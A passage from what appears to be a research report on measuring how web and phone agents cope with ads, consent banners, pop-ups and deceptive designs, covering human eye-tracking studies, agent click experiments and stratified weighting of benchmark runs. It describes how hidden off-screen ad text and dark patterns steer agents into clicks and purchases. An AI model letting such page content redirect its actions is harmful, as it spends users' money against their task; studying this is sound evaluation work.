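For ordinary paywalls, Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser cite a 2020 study that identified about 1,500 sites with paywall scripts. The presence of a script doesn't show how often visitors reach the wall. Many paywalls let people read a few articles first, so a crawler that opens one page per site with a clean profile would never trigger them. It has to open several articles in the same session. Chat scripts raise a similar problem, because the same script may show a small icon in the corner or open a window over the text.

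Companies that sell overlay tools may publish usage figures, but these describe only their customers' sites. Jha and colleagues analysed about 25 million records from illow.io, covering more than 6,000 websites that all used the company's consent banner, so the data can't be used to estimate how common banners are elsewhere. The software also created a record only when a visitor submitted a choice, which leaves out everyone who ignored the banner. A newsletter company's count of prompts shown might include visitors who ignored them, but it would still cover only its customers' sites.

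The browser draws notification requests outside the page, so they don't appear in the DOM. The crawler instead has to log each time a site calls the browser function that opens one. These requests can distract an agent only if its screenshots show the whole browser window rather than just the page.

For the remaining types, an evaluator could adapt the method of Nouwens and colleagues. The crawler would save every large element with a high z-index and a fixed position, without filtering for consent phrases. After closing the consent banner, it would have to keep checking for overlays while scrolling through the page and following a few links, because some prompts may appear only after those actions. Two people could then sort a random sample of the saved screenshots into types. Comparing the screenshots with the crawler's list would also show which overlays it missed, such as those without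 a fixed position.

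## What human attention studies add

A crawler can record where the museum's city-tours advertisement appeared and how much of the screen it covered, but not whether a visitor would notice it or how much noticing it would interfere with the visitor's task. Researchers have studied both questions in people since the late 1990s. Their results are relevant to salience, or how strongly an element draws attention regardless of how often it occurs.

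### Banner blindness

Web designers make important links distinctive so that people will find them, but in 1998 Benway described how people searching for a specific item often overlooked these links. Benway called this banner blindness and reproduced it in controlled experiments. Benway's thesis, *Banner blindness*, reports that people missed plain-text banners as well as ones that resembled advertisements, and that animation didn't help. They missed a banner more often when it was high on the page, far from the other links, apparently because they searched only the areas full of links. But when one entry in a list of search results had a brightly coloured background, people chose it more often and more quickly.

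Benway's participants sometimes overlooked a banner containing a link they needed. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, such a banner belongs to c_use, so ignoring it is a mistake. An agent that skipped everything that looked like a banner would do well on most distraction benchmarks, but it would fail at a shop that links to its returns form only from a banner. An evaluator can detect this strategy by including a few tasks that require information or a link in a banner.

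### Where people look

People who miss a link may still have looked at it. *Internet Advertising* (Drèze and Hussherr, 2003) reports usable eye-tracking data from 49 of 60 people recruited on the street in Paris. Each participant carried out five searches on web portals, such as finding information about the Louvre. They saw eight pages with one banner each and looked at an average of 3.96 banners (49%), and everyone looked at one or more.

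The researchers also divided the pages into 111 zones, one for each paragraph, picture or banner, and modelled the chance that a participant would look at each. Participants looked at banners less often than the zones' size, position and content would predict, so they must have recognised many of them in their peripheral vision. The study found no evidence that more experienced internet users were better at this, but it set a low threshold for experience, at 25 previous sessions online.

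Afterwards, only 47% of participants remembered seeing any banner. They said they recognised about a fifth of the advertisements they were shown, and were no more likely to recognise real ones than fakes. A memory test alone would have suggested that people had hardly looked at the banners. An agent's final answer can mislead in the same way, because the agent may have spent several steps on an advertisement it never mentions.

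The task affects how much people look at advertisements. Simonetti and Bigne, in *Does banner advertising still capture attention?* (2024), tracked the eyes of 100 people in Spain on a copy of a sports news page with three banners between the paragraphs. Participants first read the article, knowing that questions would follow. They then saw the page again and chose one link to click. The banners took up 10% of the content area and received 5.5% of viewing time during reading and 11.9% while participants were choosing a link.

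Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the increase may have come from having already read the text. Participants also had to click on something, so the 29% who chose an advertisement don't represent an ordinary click rate. Their choices still show how much the content matters. A charity appeal got 15 clicks and a banner inviting people to "discover a cool ad" got 13, but an advertisement for a cleaning robot got only one.

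The effect of position is less clear. During reading, the middle banner received 2.5% of viewing time, compared with 1.8% for the top one and 1.4% for the bottom one. *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people searching a page missed information in text advertisements on the right more often than in those at the top, while Benway found that high banners were easy to miss. People may notice an advertisement when it is close to what they are reading or searching, which would fit all three findings. A benchmark should therefore record both the distractor's coordinates and its distance from the agent's next target, such as the museum's opening hours.

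### Clutter and salience

A distractor also competes with everything else on the page. Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues proposed a measure of clutter called feature congestion, based on the idea that a display is cluttered if it is hard to add something that would stand out. A program examines the colour, contrast and edge directions in each small area of a screenshot. It then calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much these features vary in that area and how they vary together. In simplified form, local clutter is

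C = √det(Σ)

and the average of C over the screenshot gives a score for the page. The same matrix can be used to estimate the salience of a new element. If the element's features are t and the average features around it are μ, its salience is

Δ = √[(t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)]

With a single feature, Δ is the number of standard deviations between the element and the average of its surroundings. Suppose an advertisement has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Next to text with an average brightness of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, Δ is 6. Among product photographs with the same average and a standard deviation of 25, Δ is 1.2. An evaluator who pastes this advertisement into both pages creates two quite different distractors, even though they would be a single entry in a list of distractor types.

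These formulas describe the image but not the viewer's goal. Simonetti and Bigne's participants saw the same page in both tasks, so C and Δ did not change, but the banners' share of viewing time doubled. The formulas would also not account for the learned avoidance that Drèze and Hussherr observed. They are useful for keeping test pages within the range of real ones, but they don't predict how often people will look at an advertisement.

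### Annoyance is not task failure

The Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group, based its Better Ads Standards on studies in which people read articles on mock pages and rated the ad formats they encountered. About 66,000 people took part in the web studies, far more than in any eye-tracking experiment described here.

The ratings measure annoyance, not whether readers misunderstood the article, clicked by mistake or gave up. A ten-second countdown may irritate readers without misleading them, while a native advertisement may annoy few readers because most mistake it for a headline. The standards are therefore a good source of formats to test, but the ratings shouldn't determine how often a format appears in a benchmark or how much harm the benchmark assigns to it.

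### Using human data in a benchmark

An evaluator can use human data to set the salience of each distractor and to check that people can finish the task despite it.

To set the salience of the city-tours advertisement, the evaluator could make several versions that vary in size, contrast and distance from the opening hours. An eye tracker would then record how long people looked at each version while doing the benchmark's own task. The task has to be the same because viewing times from people choosing links would overstate how much attention an advertisement gets from someone with a specific goal. The evaluator could compare each version's viewing time per unit area with that of real advertisements on similar pages. Versions with far higher values would belong in a stress test.

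Checking that people can finish requires no special equipment, but a handful of testers can't show that a task is easy. If n people attempt a task and all succeed, the data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every tester completes a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the human failure rate is 63% for three testers and about 10% for thirty. Three successes show that the task is possible, which may be enough for a stress test, but they don't justify assuming that a person would have avoided an agent's failure.

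Human runs also show how many extra steps a distractor makes necessary, so evaluators can separate those from the steps an agent wastes. In StressWeb, for instance, pop-ups added an average of 2.7 steps per task for human testers. An agent that also needs about three more steps has probably just closed the pop-ups, while one that needs eight more has wasted around five.

### How agents respond to advertisements

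Human attention is a poor guide to salience if agents don't see what people see. Two experiments from 2025 support this objection, but the advertisements in both were often relevant to the task, and neither experiment had a human group.

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner for a romantic hotel in Paris and a sponsored hotel among the ordinary listings. They gave each agent ten tasks, such as booking a romantic Valentine's Day holiday, and ran each task ten times. In 100 runs per agent, those based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked the banner 59 times, OpenAI's Operator clicked it 47 times, and an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked it 29 times.

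Most of the tasks asked for the kind of holiday the banner offered, so these counts don't show that the agents were easily distracted. The two tasks that asked for a cheap holiday or the cheapest one are a better test. In 90% to 100% of those runs, the agents running in Browser Use chose the €139-a-night hotel, which neither advertisement promoted. An explicit price limit apparently overrode the advertising, although some agents may have clicked on an advertisement before choosing.

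Clicks can also understate an advertisement's influence. When the banner's text was made part of an image, with a separate button on top, Claude's clicks on the banner fell from 59 to 27. But Claude still clicked it or used information found only there in 75% of runs, compared with 80% before. Gemini's clicks rose from 29 to 47, and in 16% of its runs it pressed the banner's booking button, immediately backed out and chose something else. An evaluator who looked only at the final booking would miss these abandoned attempts.

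For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian newspaper's site and varied the code behind its advertisements. Three models ran in Browser Use, which relies heavily on the DOM. When they had to buy a subscription, none clicked side banners made of a linked image, even when the image contained the words "Order Now". When a real button was placed over the image, each model clicked a side banner in five to seven of ten runs. Off-screen text that sighted visitors would not see led to clicks in nine or ten of ten runs, without an added button. Operator, which works from pixels, never clicked the banners with the added button and used the site's "Subscribe" link instead.

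Eye tracking would have shown no difference between the side banner with off-screen text and the one without it. The banners offered the subscription the task required, so clicking them wasn't a mistake, but the clicks show that an agent's view of an advertisement can depend on details people don't see. Evaluators should therefore copy an advertisement's code as well as its appearance.

Scrolling and movement also affect agents differently from people. In Simonetti and Bigne's study, 93% of participants looked at all three banners while reading the article. When Nitu and colleagues hid a discount code on the tenth page of an endless feed, the agents scrolled only 0.7 to 2.5 times on average, depending on the model, and none found it. Claude read a code on the third slide of a rotating advertisement in every run, but only because it worked slowly enough for the slide to appear. For an agent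 that looks at the page intermittently, movement determines which frame it sees and may not attract its attention.

The closest thing to ordinary distraction in either experiment was a consent banner at the foot of the page. The agents only had to summarise the main article and could ignore the banner. GPT-4o left it alone in all ten runs, while Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies every time. All three saw the same banner, so its appearance can't explain the difference. When a consent box blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight of ten runs, and Claude and Gemini accepted in all ten. None of the models accepted when the box used blatantly manipulative language.

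The objection is largely right about salience. Human viewing data can help keep a distractor's appearance realistic, but they can't give the probability that an agent will follow it. The evaluator has to measure that for each agent by running each task both with and without the distractor. The objection doesn't affect the check that people can finish the task, because that check doesn't depend on how agents see.

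### People and agents on the same tasks

Some studies have compared people and agents directly on deceptive designs. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), for example, includes 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 from archived copies of real ones. Each task contains a deceptive design, such as an extra already in the basket or a question with a confusing double negative. Two hundred people who did not know about these designs made 600 attempts at the generated tasks and 1,000 at the archived ones.

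Guo and colleagues compared their five agents with 29 people on live shopping sites. The table shows how often people and agents fell for the designs in each study.

| Source | Tasks | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Generated sites | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Archived real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | All nine types | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
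| Guo and colleagues | Pop-up advertisements | 13.8% | 0–34.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Disguised advertisements | 40.0% | 16.1–54.8% |

The abstract of *DECEPTICON* puts the rate for agents at over 70%. Four of the six agents exceeded 70% on the generated sites, but only one, based on GPT-4o, did so on the real ones. The gap between people and agents is still large. On the generated tasks, people's completion rate fell from 100% without the deceptive designs to 81.0% with them, a loss of 19 points. The rate for the agent based on GPT-5 fell from 100% to 26.2%, a loss of 73.8 points. The difficulty of the designs for people can't explain the agent's additional loss of about 55 points.

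People did about equally badly in both studies, but the agents did much better in Guo and colleagues' study. GPT-5 fell for 31.7% of the designs there and 70.8% of those on Cuvin and colleagues' generated sites, although different software connected it to the browser. Cuvin and colleagues used a trial agent's results to make their generated designs harder, but only for one round, and this can't explain the high rates on real sites. The mix of designs probably explains more of the gap between the studies.

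A category name like "social proof", which covers claims about what other people like or buy, can be a poor guide to how agents will behave. In the study by Guo and colleagues, each agent avoided social proof about 93% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, agents fell for it in 60% to 94% of attempts, compared with 18% for people. One of Guo and colleagues' designs attached a line of social pressure to an unrelated free-trial offer. But if the task is to buy a good product, an agent may reasonably treat a claim about its popularity as useful information.

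Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents, either overall or on any single type of design. But there were only about 30 attempts per type, so this is weak evidence that they are equally susceptible. The screenshot-only agents avoided 65.5% of pop-up advertisements, while people avoided 86.2%. This 21-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. The human participants were also young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers. Some said they closed pop-ups by reflex without reading them, a habit that other people may not share.

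The scoring also leaves out some failures that matter for distraction. Guo and colleagues excluded 3.5% of the human attempts and 6.4% to 12.8% of the agents' because the person or agent never responded to the inserted design. In some of these runs, an agent may have kept reloading a page with a pop-up until it ran out of tries. That doesn't count as being deceived, but the user's task would still be unfinished.

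A low deception rate can also result from incompetence. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), it fell for deceptive designs in 71.2% of attempts, up from 38.5%. They conclude that more reasoning makes models more vulnerable. With the lower limit, however, the agent succeeded in only 16.4% of attempts, so at least 45% ended with neither success nor deception. An agent that gets lost before the checkout can't fall for a pre-ticked box there. In a separate test, GLM-4.5V received only the coordinates of clickable elements and fell for 6.7% of the designs, because it failed 93.3% of the time. Evaluations should report these failures separately.

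Most of these findings don't apply to ordinary clutter. Cuvin and colleagues define dark patterns as intentionally deceptive and explicitly distinguish them from advertising, so their figures of 31% and 70% don't describe how people and agents handle an honest banner. In the study by Guo and colleagues, hidden charges, pre-ticked options and trick wording caused the most trouble for both people and agents, and an ordinary advertisement has none of these. The pop-up results are the closest to ordinary clutter, though some of the pop-ups had deliberately obscure close buttons. Evaluators who want a human baseline for honest advertisements and consent banners will have to test people with those distractors.

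The newest model in either comparison is GPT-5, from 2025. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still measured substantial losses under noise with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models therefore still have the problem, but these results don't show how current agents compare with people.

One observation from *DECEPTICON* probably applies to ordinary advertising. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer on a site where a pop-up urged visitors to secure "Air Fryer B". When it could reason only briefly, it closed the pop-up as marketing and bought another model. When it could reason for longer, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign of quality and chose Air Fryer B. A benchmark that only measured whether the agent closed the pop-up would have counted both runs as successes. To detect this influence, the evaluator has to compare the agent's final choices in paired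 runs.

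## Turning measurements into a sampling distribution

A crawl produces screenshots, coordinates and logs of what appeared when. To estimate an agent's success in real use, the evaluator has to use these records to work out the share p_k of tasks in which each mix k of distractors appears, and then decide how many test runs to give each mix.

### From the site to the close button

The simplest way to build the distribution is to follow a visit from the general to the particular:

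P(visit) = P(site type) × P(page type | site type) × P(distractors present | site and page type) × P(details | distractors present, site and page type)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose 5% of an agent's page visits go to museum sites, 40% of those go to pages with visiting information, and 20% of those pages show both a consent banner and an advertisement. Then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4% of all page visits go to museum visiting-information pages that show both.

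If the benchmark's tasks already exist, they fix the site and page types, and the evaluator only has to draw which distractors appear on them. A task usually covers several pages, so the evaluator should draw distractors for the whole sequence, with cookies carried over from page to page. Otherwise the museum's banner could return on every page even after the agent has answered it.

Each distractor has a size, position, timing, content and way to dismiss it. These details depend on one another, so drawing each one separately could produce a full-screen box that blocks nothing. It is safer to pick one recorded overlay at random and copy all its details.

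Timing is easy to neglect because the simplest test program shows every distractor as the page loads. In *PrecogUI*, Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) interrupted phone agents once per task at different points. The success rate of one agent, UI-TARS, fell by 3.0 percentage points when the interruption came in the first five steps and by 16.4 points when it came after step 20. Only long tasks have a step 20, so task length may explain part of the difference. Even so, a benchmark that shows every newsletter prompt at the start could underestimate the harm of prompts that appear halfway through a task.

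### Distractors that occur together

Most surveys publish a separate rate for each distractor. Suppose a consent banner appears in 60% of tasks and a newsletter prompt in 30%. An agent completes 80% of tasks with neither, 76% with only the banner, 60% with only the prompt and 30% with both. The two rates are compatible with very different overall results:

| How the two occur | Neither | Banner only | Prompt only | Both | Expected success |
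|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 71.6% |
| Independently | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% | 66.9% |
| Prompt only where there is a banner | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 63.8% |

If q is the share of tasks with both the banner and the prompt, expected success is 71.6% minus 26 points times q. The banner alone lowers success by 4 points and the prompt alone by 20, but together they lower it by 50, which is 26 more than the sum. If the losses simply added up, expected success would not depend on q, and the separate rates of the banner and the prompt would be enough to calculate it.

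It is hard to tell from published results whether they do add up. Kang and colleagues report that ordinary agents' success rate fell from nearly 100% with no disturbances to below 20% with six. Losing about 13 percentage points per disturbance would produce that fall, but so would losing about 24% of the remaining success rate each time. After three disturbances, the success rate would be about 60% in the first case and about 45% in the second.

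Few benchmarks test combinations of disturbances. *GUI-Robust* (2025) acknowledges that its seven categories leave out compound problems such as a chain of login prompts. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) includes 24 types of disturbance for phone tasks but normally applies one at a time, as StressWeb and AgentHijack do. An evaluator can keep single-disturbance runs for diagnosis and add runs with the most common combinations.

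Ten distractors that can each be present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to test separately. Many will never appear in the survey. The evaluator can give each frequent combination its own type and group the rest into one mixed type, whose members are sampled in proportion to how often they occur.

The agent's last action can also affect what appears next. In the crawl by Sakib and colleagues, scripts loaded after the visitor consented to cookies. An average of 11 to 12 new outside domains appeared when the page reloaded or moved on after the click, compared with 1.7 when the page stayed as it was. The distribution therefore needs a separate branch for each answer to the cookie banner, because a single list of distractors per page would show the same advertisements to an agent that accepts cookies and one that refuses them.

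### Recorded pages or a fitted model

There are two ways to produce test pages from the survey. Resampling draws whole recorded pages. A fitted model stores probabilities, such as the chance that a shop's product page with a consent banner also has a newsletter prompt, and uses them to generate new combinations.

Resampling recorded pages preserves relationships that the evaluator never thought to measure. If shops with many advertisements also tend to have tiny close buttons, the resampled pages will keep that pattern. If the survey overrepresents some sites relative to their traffic, the evaluator can correct for this by drawing each page with a probability proportional to the visits it represents.

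The recordings have to include what happens after a visitor responds to the consent banner. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2021), in *The Internet with Privacy Policies*, found that pages were larger and contained far more tracking once their crawler had accepted the banner. The crawler in *RegTrack* (2026) visits each site ten times leaving the banner alone and ten times accepting everything. The number of outside domains levelled off after about five visits, although the mix of visible advertisements could take longer to settle. Recordings for an agent that refuses cookies would need a third set of visits in which the crawler refuses them too.

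The main weakness of resampling is that it can't produce combinations missing from the original sample. A combination that occurs on 0.2% of page visits has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 500 independent visits (0.998^500). Resampling also can't show what would happen if newsletter prompts became twice as common but nothing else changed.

In StressWeb, Bai and colleagues made pop-up frequency adjustable, so an evaluator can raise it without changing the task. The desktop test in *ENVS* (2026) generates its interruptions with short programs that imitate a second, harmless user of the same computer. These programs are not allowed to type or click in windows they didn't open, or touch files that the scoring depends on, and the agent must be able to recover within a few actions. These rules keep tasks solvable, but they don't make the interruptions as frequent as real ones.

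Using a model is risky because it fills gaps in the data with assumptions. A model that treats all overlays as independent will sometimes put a pay-or-accept wall and an ordinary consent banner on the same page, although the wall normally replaces the banner. It will also get q wrong in the example above. A model that includes every dependence would need more data than most surveys collect.

Resampling is the better default for estimating how often an agent will succeed in real use, because its errors come mostly from having too few pages and shrink as the survey grows. A model is more useful for stress tests and for asking how agents would perform if the web changed. The two methods can also be combined. The test set that Kang and colleagues built for their phone agents draws on 574 abnormal screens captured from real use and 217 synthetic disturbances. An evaluator could similarly resample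 whole pages for the common cases and generate pages for the rare ones, as long as the generated pages are weighted by how often the survey suggests those cases occur.

### Dividing 400 runs among the types

Suppose the survey finds no overlay in 50% of tasks, a consent banner in 35%, a newsletter prompt in 14% and a full-page advertisement in 1%. To keep the example simple, no task has more than one overlay. The agent's success rates are 80%, 76%, 60% and 20%, respectively, and the evaluator can do 400 runs.

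Survey statisticians call groups like these four types strata. Under proportional allocation, each stratum gets runs in proportion to how often it occurs, so the full-page advertisement gets four. Under equal allocation, each stratum gets 100. The plain mean of those 400 runs would be 59%, but it would weight the full-page advertisement as if it appeared in a quarter of all tasks.

Weights correct this. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the standard estimator for stratified household surveys, which works the same way for runs:

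Ŝ = (w_1 y_1 + … + w_n y_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Here y_i is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and w_i is the type's share of tasks divided by its share of runs. A run without an overlay gets a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2. The others get 1.4 for consent banners, 0.56 for newsletter prompts and 0.04 for full-page advertisements. The weighted estimate is

0.50 × 80% + 0.35 × 76% + 0.14 × 60% + 0.01 × 20% = 75.2%

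which is 16 points above the plain mean. With n_k runs of type k, its standard error is

SE = √[ p_1² s_1(1 − s_1)/n_1 + … + p_K² s_K(1 − s_K)/n_K ]

or 2.6 points for 100 runs of each type. Proportional allocation needs no weights and brings the standard error down to 2.1 points, but it reveals almost nothing about the full-page advertisement. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all four runs 41% of the time.

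| Allocation | No overlay | Consent banner | Newsletter prompt | Full-page ad | SE, overall | SE, full-page ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Proportional | 200 | 140 | 56 | 4 | 2.1 points | 20.0 points |
| Compromise | 160 | 120 | 70 | 50 | 2.2 points | 5.7 points |

The compromise in the last row loses a tenth of a point of overall precision but produces a usable estimate for the rare type. Kalton and colleagues recommend the same approach for national surveys that must also produce estimates for small regions. They add that the most precise overall estimate comes from sampling each stratum in proportion to its standard deviation as well as its size. That makes almost no difference in this example, where the full-page advertisement would still get only four runs.

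Weighting the distractor types correctly doesn't fix an unrepresentative mix within a type. If most real newsletter prompts have a visible close button but half of those in the test don't, the 60% success rate is wrong for real prompts. The 100 newsletter runs should be a random draw from the recorded prompts or be weighted to match them.

### How much information the runs contain

The effective sample size is a quick measure of how much precision the weights cost:

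n_eff = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

With 100 runs of each type, the effective sample size is 400²/627.5, or about 255. The overall estimate from these 400 runs is about as precise as one from 255 runs drawn at random in natural proportions. The compromise allocation has an effective sample size of about 349.

This formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that the strata have the same average and variance. In the example they don't, and a direct comparison of variances gives 278 instead of 255. The discrepancy can be much larger. To estimate total spending by mental health organisations, Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, drew a sample of 50, giving those with more beds a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula put the effective size at about 8. A formula that accounts for the link between beds and spending put it at about 70, because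 larger organisations spend more and the unequal selection therefore made the estimate more precise. A web survey that deliberately favours popular sites could run into the same problem, so an evaluator should report the standard error and treat the effective size as a rough check.

Both calculations also assume that every run is independent, which is seldom true if the evaluator runs the same task several times. For a sample made up of groups, Kalton and colleagues give the factor by which the variance grows:

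D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of observations per group and ρ measures how similar they are. In household surveys ρ is often below 0.05, but it can be high for something like access to a clinic, which everyone in a village either has or lacks. Repeated runs of one task probably resemble the clinic, since an agent that solves a task once will often solve it again.

Suppose the 100 runs of each type consist of 20 tasks with five runs each, and ρ is 0.5. Then D is 3, and the 100 runs contain as much information as 33 independent ones. The overall standard error rises from 2.6 to 4.5 points. It rises further if all four types use the same 20 tasks, because an unusually hard set of tasks would then lower all four success rates. Sharing tasks makes the estimated differences between types more precise, so it suits a stress test better than a forecast. For a forecast, running 100 tasks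 once each would be better than running 20 tasks five times each.

Calculating ρ isn't strictly necessary, because an evaluator can bootstrap whole tasks instead. Sakib and colleagues used this method for a similar problem with pages from the same site. They drew whole sites at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much the result varied.

### Reweighting AgentHijack

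Reweighting also works on published scores if the benchmark reports each type separately. Sun and colleagues report separate scores for AgentHijack's nine corruptions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 10.28% of tasks with pop-ups and an average of 19.11% with the other eight corruptions. The table shows UI-TARS-1.5-7B's overall score next to that of the older but larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO for different shares of pop-ups, with the remaining weight split evenly among the other corruptions.

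| Weight on pop-ups | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| 11.1% (all nine equal) | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

The larger model overtakes the smaller one when pop-ups make up about 34% of the mix. The larger model's overall score barely changes with the weights because its score with pop-ups, 15.51%, is close to its average for the other corruptions.

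In all three rows, every task still has a disturbance. If pop-ups appeared in 5% of tasks and nothing disturbed the other 95%, UI-TARS-1.5-7B would score 23.5% and UI-TARS-72B-DPO 22.0%. For these two models, the share of undisturbed tasks matters more than the exact mix of corruptions.

With equal weights, the average depends on how finely the designers divided their list. If Sun and colleagues had counted chat pop-ups and software-update pop-ups as two types, with the same score for both, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average over the corruptions would have fallen from 18.1% to 17.3% with no new results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same flaw in its own method for combining benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight.

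### When the shares are uncertain

The 2.6-point standard error in the 400-run example treats the shares as known. In practice they come from a survey with errors of its own. If the survey covered m independent tasks, the error in the shares adds a second component:

SE from the shares = √[ (p_1 s_1² + … + p_K s_K² − S²) / m ]

With 300 surveyed tasks, the survey contributes a standard error of 0.5 points, so the combined standard error, √(2.6² + 0.5²), is still about 2.6. The survey's contribution is small because the agent does about equally well on the two most common task types, so mistaking one for the other hardly changes the result. Evaluating an agent that scored 80% on one and 30% on the other would require a much better survey.

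Systematic error is often a bigger concern than random error. For instance, the crawl behind the 14% figure for newsletter prompts might have missed half of them. If the true share were 28%, with correspondingly fewer tasks free of overlays, expected success would fall from 75.2% to 72.4%. A larger crawl that missed prompts at the same rate would give 14% again, with a narrower margin of error. The evaluator should therefore calculate the result for several plausible shares and state whether the conclusion changes.

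Estimated shares are least certain for rare distractor types. When Zhang and colleagues took fixed samples of 2% from the top 100,000 domains, their estimate for the rarest of three security faults came within 5% of its true value in 10.4% of attempts. The fault affected about 0.8% of domains, so a sample of 2,000 contained about 15 cases on average. A survey of 300 tasks would contain about three full-page advertisements, and a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9% for the true share.

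This range hardly matters for overall success, since moving from one end to the other changes the estimate by about 1.5 points, but it matters a great deal for costs. Suppose the agent buys an unwanted $200 subscription in 30% of the tasks with a full-page advertisement. At a 1% share, the expected cost is 60 cents per task, but the survey is compatible with costs from about 12 cents to $1.74. More runs with the advertisement would make the 30% more precise but wouldn't narrow the cost range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the share.

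An evaluator who cares about such events needs two separate samples. The first oversamples the advertisement in the test to measure how often the agent makes the purchase, because four runs would miss the problem 24% of the time. The second is a larger or more targeted survey to measure how often the advertisement appears. If it never appears in 300 tasks, the evaluator still can't set its share to zero, because the upper 95% bound is about 1%. At that bound the cost would again be 60 cents per task, which may be too much to ignore.

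### What to publish

A single weighted score is useful only to readers whose agents meet the same mix of distractors. Language-model benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared ways of choosing a benchmark's questions that produced different mixes of subjects. In slightly more than half of the comparisons, for both English and Korean, the change in mix significantly shifted a model's ranks.

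An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the weights with the success rate and number of runs for each distractor type and for the runs without distractors. The weights need a source, a date, and the country, device and browser profile behind them, and any assumed weights should be labeled as assumed. Someone whose users rarely see consent banners can then substitute different weights and recalculate the score in a minute.

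Every loss should be reported with the agent's success rate without distractors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, unexpected screens such as advertisements and permission requests lowered the success rate of one agent, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, by only 2.27 points, but lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 29.54. The researchers point out that GUI-Owl-1.5-4B had solved only 43.10% of tasks without disturbances and therefore had less to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, since 43% leaves room for a far larger drop, but a reader who saw only the 2.27 might mistake a mediocre agent for a very good one. Liu and colleagues also report the average number of extra steps, which shows the effect of distractors that delay an agent without making it fail.

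Rates of harmful actions belong in a separate column, with the kind of harm named, so that readers can decide for themselves how much each kind matters. Publishing the result of each run with its task, type and weight also lets other researchers bootstrap whole tasks, merge types that turn out to behave alike, or split a type whose distractors differ in some important way, such as whether they have a close button. Reweighting can't estimate the effect of a combination that no run contained, so the results should also list the combinations tested.

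## Placing distractors in a test environment

After choosing the distractors and their frequencies, the evaluator has to place them on pages the agent will use. These pages can come from a live website, a recorded snapshot, a working copy of a real site, or a site generated for the test.

| Environment | What is real | What stays fixed | What the evaluator can reset | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
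| Live website | The site, its advertisements and its overlays | Almost nothing | The browser profile | Repeatability and safe purchases |
| Recorded snapshot | The page's look and code on the day of recording | Everything in the recording | Everything | Pages and responses that nobody recorded |
| Copy of a real site | The layout and much of the content | Starting data, often dates too | Everything, including orders and accounts | Functions the builders left out, possibly including distractors |
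| Generated site | Some images, facts and design ideas | Starting data | Everything | The link to any particular site |

### Live websites

On the museum's live site, the city-tours advertisement comes from a real ad auction and the consent banner from real consent software. But the site may block the agent or change before the next run. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live sites, and that 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older benchmark, were out of date because websites had changed. A blocked run gives no information about distraction, so the evaluator should report it separately from a failed run.

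Paired runs are difficult on live sites. An ad blocker can produce the undisturbed run, but it may also remove parts of the page that the task needs. Two disturbed runs will usually contain different advertisements. The evaluator can clear the browser's cookies but can't undo an order the agent has placed or a message it has sent.

Automated visits also cost advertisers money, because many advertisers pay each time an ad appears or someone clicks on it. Suppose an evaluation has 400 runs of five pages each, with four ads per page, and advertisers pay $3 per thousand appearances. The 8,000 appearances would cost them $24, and 20 clicks at $1 each would bring the total to $44. Training an agent on a million such runs would cost them $60,000 before any clicks. Advertising networks try to filter out automated traffic but may miss some of it, and a site that receives a lot of it could be suspected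 of fraud.

Recording each advertisement once and replaying it avoids most of this cost. Adscraper can block the landing page during recording, which prevents a visit to the advertiser's site, but the ad network may still charge for the click.

### Recorded snapshots

An evaluator can save a snapshot of a page's code, pictures and text, then add the distractor, as Wu and colleagues did for RealGUINoise. Every agent gets the same page, and reloading restores it. But if nobody searched a museum's site during the recording, its search box can't return results. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that on any replayed site, an agent can do only what the captured content and the replay software allow.

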